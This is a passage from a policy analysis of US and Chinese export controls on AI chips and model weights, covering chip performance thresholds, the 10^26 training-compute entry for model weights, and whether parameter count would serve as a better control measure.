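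In October 2022 BIS therefore added new entries for AI hardware, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*). According to BIS (2025), the entries were meant to keep China and other countries of concern from obtaining technology they could use to threaten US national security.

A chip fell under 3A090 if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. MTOPS had left out interconnect speed, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips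 idle.

The A100, then a standard AI chip from the American company Nvidia, met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China that had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It modified the newer and faster H100 in the same way and sold that version as the H800. Neither the A800 nor the H800 needed a licence under the new entry.

Like the entry for frequency changers, 3A090 applied only to products that met all its conditions. AI chip designers could therefore choose which condition to miss, and Nvidia chose the one that mattered less to its customers.

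### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS rewrote the entry a year later. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the change as replacing four detailed sub-paragraphs with two simplified ones. The interconnect condition disappeared, and the processing score acquired a formal name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

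The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' advertised figures usually count both already, so they don't need doubling. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. With 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 also gives 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting the speed for a different bit length. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

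The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, so it now needed a licence, and so did the H800, at about 15,800.

A threshold for each chip brings back the cluster problem, since a designer could divide a powerful chip into several smaller ones and let the buyer recombine them. To deal with this, BIS added performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.04. The strictest part of the entry applies to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Half an A100 would have a TPP of only 2,496, but its density would still be 6.04, so the entry would cover it. A second, less strict part covers chips in a band below these figures.

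Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls outside the lower band. The band covers chips of moderate density with a TPP of at least 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 2,368. It also covers chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, but only if their density is at least 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, which helps a great deal in running a finished model, but neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. In April 2025 the government stopped relying on the formula for this chip and sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named export needs a licence. The government began granting licences for the H20 that August.

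### Chip thresholds in 2026

Exporters still classified AI chips by calculating TPP in May 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog (2026). The threshold for needing a licence remained 4,800. The main change that year was a rule from BIS (2026), in force since 15 January, under which officials review applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, still needs a licence but qualifies for this review, so a sale to China might go ahead.

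The January rule attached conditions to these sales, including adequate security at the recipient and independent testing in the United States to confirm the chip's specifications, so officials don't have to rely on the manufacturer's data sheet. BIS also presumes that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest part of 3A090 unless the factories that make or package them show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, a November rule narrowed the ways they can do so for chips from designers without approved or authorised status, and limited Chinese companies' remote use of a data centre's chips to 12,000,000 TPP, or about 2,400 A100s.

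The EU has moved in the same direction. Its 2025 update did not change the general computer threshold but added entries for certain integrated circuits (3A501.a.16) and for computers that contain them (4A507).

### Did the controls delay anyone?

A threshold that has to rise every few years may still keep the best machines from a buyer in the meantime. In 1998 GAO looked for foreign suppliers that could have replaced American ones in tier 3 countries. Its testimony *Export Controls* reports that US manufacturers had lost no sales there to foreign competitors, and that officials believed the computers Russia, China and India had built themselves were limited. Tier 3 countries seemed unable to get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-US suppliers without restriction. A buyer who was refused a licence in 1998 therefore probably went without, used a slower machine or broke the rules.

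After the United States had refused several exports to Russia for nuclear-related work, a Russian weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirements. It would have had little reason to do so if equivalent machines had been easy to buy elsewhere. By 2000, though, computer clusters had considerably weakened this argument.

Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 AI chips to fall just below two different control thresholds, and how much performance buyers lost depended on which property the threshold limited. The A800 had a third less interconnect speed than the A100 but the same arithmetic speed, a modest loss that skilled engineers could partly work around. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so customers lost most of what they wanted for training. To train a large model at the same peak rate, they would need nearly seven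 times as many chips, plus more electricity and networking.

The evidence of delay concerns access to machines, and it is much harder to show that the delays affected anyone's weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules and the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS Cray. The study behind the government's threshold decisions could not establish which countries could use fast computers productively for which military purposes, because the US security agencies had provided few answers.

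Governments can also recover from some failures to control computers and chips. The United States spent two years negotiating over the 16 IBM machines, and in October 1999 Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre. Negotiation could not retrieve copied model weights, so a control parameter for weights would have to identify the dangerous models before the first unlicensed transfer.

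## What would a training-compute threshold catch?

The United States wrote its first control list entry for model weights in January 2025, using training compute as the control parameter and setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. How exporters count the operations partly determines which models the entry covers.

### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, one line of arithmetic gives a good estimate:

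training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The formula counts every token the model processes in training, including repeats. Active parameters are the learned numbers the model uses on each token.

The 6 is the number of training operations for each active parameter and token. Two are for making a prediction, when the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. The other four are for working backwards from the error, when the computer calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on each input, at two operations apiece. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues, 2020) popularised the formula. BIS included the same derivation in its 2025 entry as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the size of the training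 data.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its learned numbers on every token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model. It consists partly of many smaller networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion learned numbers in total, 37 billion active on each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

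6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who used the total of 671 billion by mistake would get 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

Officials can check such a figure against chip records. DeepSeek reports that this stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. If every chip had run at its peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic the whole time, the total would have been 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so the true figure must be well below that. An official with complete chip records could therefore be sure that the run stayed under 10^26 operations without trusting DeepSeek's account of its data.

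The formula works best for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The model generates many attempts that it never learns from directly, so developers have to count the compute for this stage separately.

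### Where the number came from

The figure of 10^26 first appeared in US policy in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The order did not include a rationale for the figure, which was a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about a fifth of the threshold.

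The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a week after the export rule with the same 10^26 threshold took effect.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, also use a 10^26 threshold. They mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If a harmless model is covered, its developer has some extra paperwork under these laws but could lose foreign customers under an export control.

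### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the learned parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, regardless of its purpose. BIS added three technical notes and two exclusions.

The count included pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular purpose. It left out collecting and selecting the training data. Unlike TPP, the score for chips, BIS's count did not weight operations by the bit length of the numbers involved, so an 8-bit multiplication counted the same as a 32-bit one.

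One of the notes covered training data generated by another AI model. A small model can learn a great deal from a large model's output, and counting only the small model's training operations would miss the computation behind the large one. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter also had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the exporter had to add the operations used to train it.

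Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly half of them on text written by its own unpublished large model. The large model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and writing the text took another 10^24. These add up to 1.11 × 10^26 operations for the small model, so the entry covers it. If an open-weight model had written the text instead, the total would be 2.1 × 10^25.

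This closed an obvious gap, but made the figure harder for some exporters to calculate. A company that trained on output from a competitor's closed model would need to know the competitor's training compute, which is usually a trade secret. Without it, the company might be unable to classify its model, even with full records of its own work.

#### The exclusions

Open-weight models were exempt. Developers could also train an open-weight model further without bringing it under control, up to a limit. In the entry, BIS set the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 per cent of a benchmark figure described below, whichever was higher. In its accompanying explanation, the first number was 2 × 10^25. The discrepancy was probably a slip, but it left unclear which number applied to a company using 2.2 × 10^25 additional operations.

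The other exclusion covered closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a closed model if a stronger one was freely available. Officials would identify the most capable open-weight model using a combination of widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), then estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that estimate were exempt, so the effective threshold was the larger of 10^26 operations and the estimate.

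If someone had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have left the list without any change to the regulations. Better algorithms would normally reduce the number of operations needed to match the published model, but BIS specified that the number should not fall for that reason, so that an exempt model would stay exempt.

The exclusion compared operations, although it was meant to compare capability. BIS noted that closed developers had private methods for getting more capability from the same computation. A closed model trained with slightly fewer than X operations could therefore have been more capable than any open-weight model and still been exempt. The exclusion also relied on capability tests, which a compute threshold is supposed to avoid, and the entry did not name the benchmarks. Exporters could rely on guidance from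 BIS, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if either had been published. Otherwise they could ask BIS for a ruling through a procedure set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text.

#### The reasons for 10^26

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a given model design, more training compute correlates with better performance. It also noted that developers set a compute budget before training starts. The agency promised to consider other measures if better ones became available.

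It gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, models trained with less compute already had comparable foreign alternatives, and copies of their weights were stored all over the world, so controlling them would achieve little. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to threaten US security.

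The argument about foreign availability is easy to check. Seven of the models Epoch AI later listed above 10^25 operations came from companies in China, France and Saudi Arabia. The argument about danger is harder to assess, because BIS published no test results linking a particular ability to 10^26 operations. GAO had made much the same complaint about computer thresholds 25 years earlier.

#### A strict control that never applied

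Exporters of model weights above the threshold needed a licence for every destination, and officials would presume denial unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. A licence exception covered most transfers to recipients from that group, subject to security conditions. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. It put no new restrictions on customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

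Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the formal rescission on 19 November 2026. No exporter had to classify a model under 4E091 for actual compliance, so there is no record of how well its notes worked in practice.

### Which models are above the threshold?

Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025, and could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that level. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. As of July 2026, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

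| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 |

These counts include only publicly known models. They also treat a model and its later versions as one, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it count once. A licensing office would have to handle more cases than these counts imply, because each version has its own weights.

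Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 as high-precision and gave no number for eight. Where a developer had published too little about its training, Epoch AI often estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move GPT-4.5 to the other side of 10^26. Outsiders can check training compute well if they have the developer's records, but not from the model alone.

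More recent evidence suggests that many leading models of 2026 would have fallen outside the entry. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A reply to the post notes that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

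If so, a threshold of 10^26 might have caught the two models that the Commerce Department singled out in June 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and missed most of Anthropic's other models. That would be a good result if only the largest models posed serious dangers. But BIS had expected 10^26 to separate the leading models of 2024 from the next generation, and Anthropic seems to have surpassed those 2024 models repeatedly without crossing the threshold.

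### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable single measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. They say that it is quantifiable and rises with capability, that developers can calculate it before they train or release a model, and that outsiders can verify it. They add that because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small companies or most university researchers.

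Knowing the training compute early is especially useful under export controls. A developer with a compute budget of 3 × 10^26 operations can plan, before training starts, where to store the weights and which foreign staff may have access to them. With a capability test, it would have to finish at least part of the training first.

Training compute also leaves traces outside the company. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has records of how many the developer used and for how long. If the developer owns them, there are purchase records and electricity bills. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues (2025) likewise value training compute because regulators can quantify it, estimate it before training and verify it afterwards.

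Training compute predicts a model's overall performance better than it predicts any particular skill. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) used the results of smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score over a broad set of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks.

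For export control, a few individual tasks matter most, such as finding software flaws or helping to design a pathogen. Owen's results suggest that training compute predicts a model's general ability well, but predicts much less reliably whether it can do one of these tasks.

### What the total leaves out

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, led the AI company Cohere's research lab when she wrote *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the thresholds in the US executive order and the EU's AI Act shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's lab made a similar case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Cohere develops AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, but other developers' results support several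 of the objections.

Data quality can also affect how capable a model is for a given amount of compute. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) describes phi-1, a small Microsoft programming model trained on carefully filtered code and on textbook-style lessons written by another AI model. By the 6ND formula, training took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Phi-1 solved 51 per cent of the problems in a standard set of short Python exercises, while StarCoder, an open-weight programming model that took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, solved 34 per cent. Phi-1 therefore did better with less than half a per cent of the compute, but the test was narrow and the comparison excludes the compute used to train the model that wrote the lessons.

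Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because it can greatly change a model while adding little to the compute total. In 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt in a difficult mathematics competition rose from 16 to 78 per cent. This took 101,000 hours of chip time, less than 4 per cent of the chip time used to train V3. The model's total training compute was far below 10^26 both before and after.

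Some developers have since used far more compute for this stage. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run Grok 4's reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. An estimate based only on pre-training tokens would miss a large part of such a model's training compute.

The training-compute total excludes computation done when the model is used. A reasoning model can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or make many attempts and choose among them. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each. It solved 93 per cent when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and used a scoring program to pick the best. The weights and training compute were the same in both cases.

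Specialised models can also be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is six times the executive order's biological threshold but less than a hundredth of its general one. BIS's rule gave a model trained on biological sequences as an example of the danger, yet 4E091 had no lower threshold for such models.

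Finally, training becomes more efficient over time. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, and DeepSeek reported that its model scored higher than Llama on most benchmarks.

### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. They would use the threshold to find models worth a closer look and require the developer to notify the government, then decide on safeguards using capability tests and risk assessments. Pistillo and colleagues also see the threshold as an initial filter.

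When a threshold is used as a filter, catching some harmless models is acceptable because reviewers will clear them on closer inspection. Missing dangerous models is a bigger problem, because nobody reviews the models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler limit their argument to general-purpose models, so another rule would have to cover specialised ones. One possibility is a separate biological threshold, like the one in the executive order, though it would have to be so low that it would also cover many ordinary research models.

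Chip controls partly answer the objection about computation at the time of use, because they limit some of what a training threshold misses. Whoever obtains the weights has to repeat that computation for every task and needs the chips to perform it. A government with a large data centre can make a thousand attempts at each problem more easily than a small group with a few servers. Chip controls do little, however, about skills that reinforcement learning has already built into the weights.

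Heim and Koessler's defence fits a reporting duty better than it fits 4E091. An export licence can work as a filter if officials examine each application on its merits. But 4E091 carried a presumption of denial for most of the world, so crossing 10^26 nearly settled the outcome, and their argument gives little support to such a rule. Hooker proposed instead that thresholds change with the field and that compute be combined with other indicators of risk. The exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open-weight one was a step in that direction, since it tied the threshold to what was freely available.

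Some of the remaining weaknesses come from how training compute is defined. A model may come from several training runs, possibly by different companies, and its abilities may come partly from other models or from methods that add little to the compute total. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examine such techniques and recommend that lawmakers account for them. The general remedy is to count all the compute that contributed to the final weights, across all runs and companies, using one agreed method. 4E091 partly did this in its notes on later training and generated data.

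A fuller count is harder to produce, though, especially for an exporter that has only the files of another firm's model. The 6ND formula requires the number of training tokens, which the exporter can't determine by inspecting the weights.

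## Would the number of parameters be a better measure?

One clear advantage of parameter count over training compute and capability evaluation is that anyone who holds the weights can work out the exact figure. The files record the dimensions of each table of learned numbers, so a short program can calculate the size of each table and add up the results without any training records. A company that resells another firm's model can do this, and so can a licensing officer who doubts the company's declaration.

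Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, a mixture-of-experts model, shows how the count works. Qwen, the team that develops it, describes the published version as having 92 layers with 512 experts in each. In the usual design an expert consists of three tables, which here would measure 8,192 by 2,048:

- one expert: 3 × 8,192 × 2,048 = 50.3 million numbers;
- one layer of experts: 512 × 50.3 million = 25.8 billion;
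- all 92 layers: 92 × 25.8 billion = 2.37 trillion.

The remaining parts of the network bring the total to about the 2.4 trillion that Alibaba advertises.

An entry would still have to define which parameters count. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.7 trillion for the August 2026 release, although DeepSeek built both on the same structure. The difference is probably due to an extra module that DeepSeek attached to speed up text generation. The cloud company Vultr describes another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, as having 125 billion parameters "along with" a 51-billion-parameter table for short sequences of tokens. Including the table makes the model about 40 per cent larger. A technical note could settle such cases, much as the MTCR's long definition of payload does for rockets.

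### More text instead of more parameters

Around 2020, developers improved their models largely by making them bigger, so parameter count was a fair guide to ability. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind examined how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

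To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Although Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, it scored more than 7 percentage points higher on an exam covering 57 subjects.

If every developer followed the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, parameter count could substitute for training compute, because the 6ND formula would become 120N², where N is the number of parameters. A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters on every token would take 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would correspond to about 0.9 trillion parameters.

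But the ratio only makes training efficient, and developers also pay to run the model for every customer. Smaller models cost less to run, so many developers train them on far more text than the ratio suggests. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens, or over 110 per parameter. It is therefore no longer possible to tell how much training a model has had from its parameter count alone.

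### Total and active parameters

Because mixture-of-experts models have both a total and an active parameter count, an entry would have to specify which one it uses. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, Kimi K3 sends each token through 16 of 896 experts, so it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. The total is 27 times the active count in Kimi K3, 25 times in Qwen3.8-Max and 33 times in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

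The total parameter count determines how much memory a user needs, and the active parameter count determines how much arithmetic the model does per token. The two can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but only an eighth as many active ones. By the 6ND formula, its pre-training took roughly 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter as much as Llama's. Under an entry based on active parameters, Llama would count as much the larger model, although V4-Pro is far more capable.

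The active parameter count also depends partly on a setting that the user can change. In *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, Baidu's ERNIE Team (2026) cut the number of experts used per token to a quarter in an experimental version of its model, and the average score on seven tests fell only from 75.55 to 74.43. An exporter could ship a model with a low setting, and the buyer could raise it again.

The total is harder to change, but a developer that plans ahead can reduce it. During pre-training, the ERNIE Team sometimes used only part of the network, so that smaller versions would also work on their own. It then extracted a version with 35.8 per cent of the parameters and gave it the same later training as the full model. This version averaged 75.17 on the seven tests, less than half a point below the full model. A 2.4-trillion-parameter model reduced in the same proportion would have about 860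 billion parameters. An exporter with only the finished files of someone else's model would find this harder.

### Distillation and lower precision

Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, can raise the small model's ability without adding parameters. In its January 2025 report on the R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model. The model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 73 per cent after training on examples produced mostly by the much larger R1.

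Lower numerical precision makes a model's files smaller without changing its parameter count. Developers can store each weight in 16 bits or round it to 8 or 4, usually with a modest loss of ability. The weights of Qwen3.8-Max take up 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits and about 1.2 terabytes at 4 bits. NVIDIA (2026) published a 4-bit copy and still lists it at 2.4 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI prepared Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights during its later training, which helps limit the loss of ability.

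An entry should therefore count parameters, not gigabytes. The counting program has to account for the storage format, because some formats pack two 4-bit numbers into one byte. A program that counted each byte as one parameter would report 1.2 trillion parameters for a model that has 2.4 trillion.

### A two-trillion-parameter line

China's draft export rules of October 2026 include a threshold of two trillion parameters, which can be tested on real models. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, Rong (荣, 2026) places Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above the threshold and DeepSeek-V4-Pro below it.

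The developers' figures mostly confirm this. Moonshot AI gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, Alibaba (2026) gives 2.4 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max, and DeepSeek gives 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. Baidu claims 2.4 trillion for ERNIE 5.0, according to China Daily (2026), but describes the model in its technical report only as "trillion-parameter". Baidu has not published the weights, so outsiders cannot count the parameters.

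The table compares these models with two smaller ones on three tests. Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions from many academic fields, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Terminal Bench 2.1 has practical tasks at a computer's command line. The scores are percentages from the developers' own pages, and the models did not use tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond | Terminal Bench 2.1 |
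|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 43.5 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 43.6 | 92.6 | 86.6 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 2.4 trillion | under 3% of total | 25.8 | 86.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August release | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 42.7 | – | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preview | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 37.7 | 90.1 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July release | 284 billion | 13 billion | 37.8 | – | 82.7 |
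| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 30.8 | 89.2 | 73.0 |

The line separates models that perform about equally well. The August release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within a point of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max on Humanity's Last Exam and scores between them on Terminal Bench. Cybergym, the test closest to a government's concerns, measures whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software. DeepSeek reports a Cybergym score of 83.3 for V4-Pro and 80.0 for Kimi K3, the larger model.

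ERNIE 5.0 is above the line but has the weakest scores in the table. It has almost 90 times as many parameters as Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model, yet Qwen reports better results for the smaller model on both tests in the table that the two have in common. Qwen also reports a score of 90.3 for that model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, where ERNIE 5.0 scores 76.2.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ERNIE 5.0. Baidu released it in January 2026, about seven months before Qwen3.8-Max, and it also generates images, video and speech, which these tests do not measure. But a fixed threshold would treat old and new models alike. Rong points out that ERNIE 5.0 is the only one of the three models above the threshold that the draft's exemption for published technology would not cover. A threshold based on size alone would therefore restrict the weakest of the three and leave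 the published versions of the other two unrestricted.

### The same count, different abilities

Parameter count can quickly become a poor guide to capability, even among one company's models. DeepSeek's July release of V4-Flash outscored its V4-Pro preview on all ten tests that the company reports, with less than a fifth of the parameters. It led by only a tenth of a point on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but on Cybergym it scored 76.7 to the preview's 52.7.

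V4-Pro's score on Cybergym then rose from 52.7 to 83.3 between the preview and the August release, with almost no change in the model's size. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it rose from 12.8 to 62.7. DeepSeek specifies its testing software only for the August release, so part of the gain may come from better elicitation. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the Commerce Department restricted in June, scored 83.1 on Cybergym in DeepSeek's table with a fallback in place. Moonshot AI says the fallback may have lowered the model's scores on another test. A licensing officer who cleared the V4-Pro preview because of its size would have cleared the August release for the same reason.

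Parameter count works better for models of the same generation from the same developer. The August release of V4-Pro beat the July release of V4-Flash on every test in DeepSeek's table, and Qwen3.8-Max beat Qwen3.8-27B on all three tests in the table above.

Size also helps a model remember facts. DeepSeek trained the base versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash on more than 32 trillion tokens each. V4-Pro, the larger model, scored slightly higher on a general exam (90.1 against 88.7) but much higher on a test of factual recall (55.2 against 30.1). ERNIE 5.0 also did well on SimpleQA, another test of recall, scoring 74.0 against 69.3 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

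A government worried mainly about what a model has memorised, such as details of weapons chemistry, would therefore have some reason to look at parameter count. But a user can often make up for missing facts by giving the model documents or a search tool. The gap between V4-Pro and V4-Flash was much smaller on reasoning problems. At the longest reasoning setting, the preview versions scored 93.5 and 91.6 on LiveCodeBench.

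Independent results also suggest that a much smaller model can come close. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's August release scores 53, according to DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers the model. Qwen3.8-27B scores 52, according to the forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. The scores are comparable only if they come from the same edition of the index. V4-Pro is still clearly better on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal Bench, so the averages hide some of its advantage.

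For export control, a small capable model can be a greater concern than a large one because more people can use it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that few teams can run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model themselves. Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and people in the forum thread run it on their own computers. A high parameter threshold would exempt models that run on a single graphics card while restricting those that need a data centre.

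Exporters could also avoid the threshold by sending only part of a model. Developers can store the results of further training in a small add-on file, or adapter, which works only with the original weights. If the original is an open-weight model, the exporter needs to send only the adapter, which may have less than 1 per cent as many parameters. To cover such exports, a control entry would have to count the parameters of the combined model, and the shipped files would no longer be enough to check that count.

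### A check at the point of transfer

Parameter count is more useful for checking other claims about a model than for deciding whether it needs a licence. Suppose a company has a licence to send a particular model to a data centre abroad. An inspector could compare the number of layers, the number of experts and the total parameter count in the files with those in the licence. A mismatch would show that the files hold a different model, but a match would not prove that they hold the right version, because the V4-Pro preview and its August release would look nearly the same. To confirm the version, the inspector would need a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the exact contents of the approved files.

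The parameter count can also help officials check a developer's declared training compute. The model's files and their settings give the number of active parameters, which is one of the two unknowns in the 6ND formula. Qwen3.8-27B would have needed more than 600 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, about 19 times the 32 trillion that DeepSeek reports for V4. An official could therefore accept that its pre-training was below that threshold without seeing any records. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, or five times DeepSeek's total, so the official could be less certain. Neither calculation covers reinforcement learning, so the official would still have to ask the developer about it.

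## How fast do better algorithms erode a fixed compute threshold?

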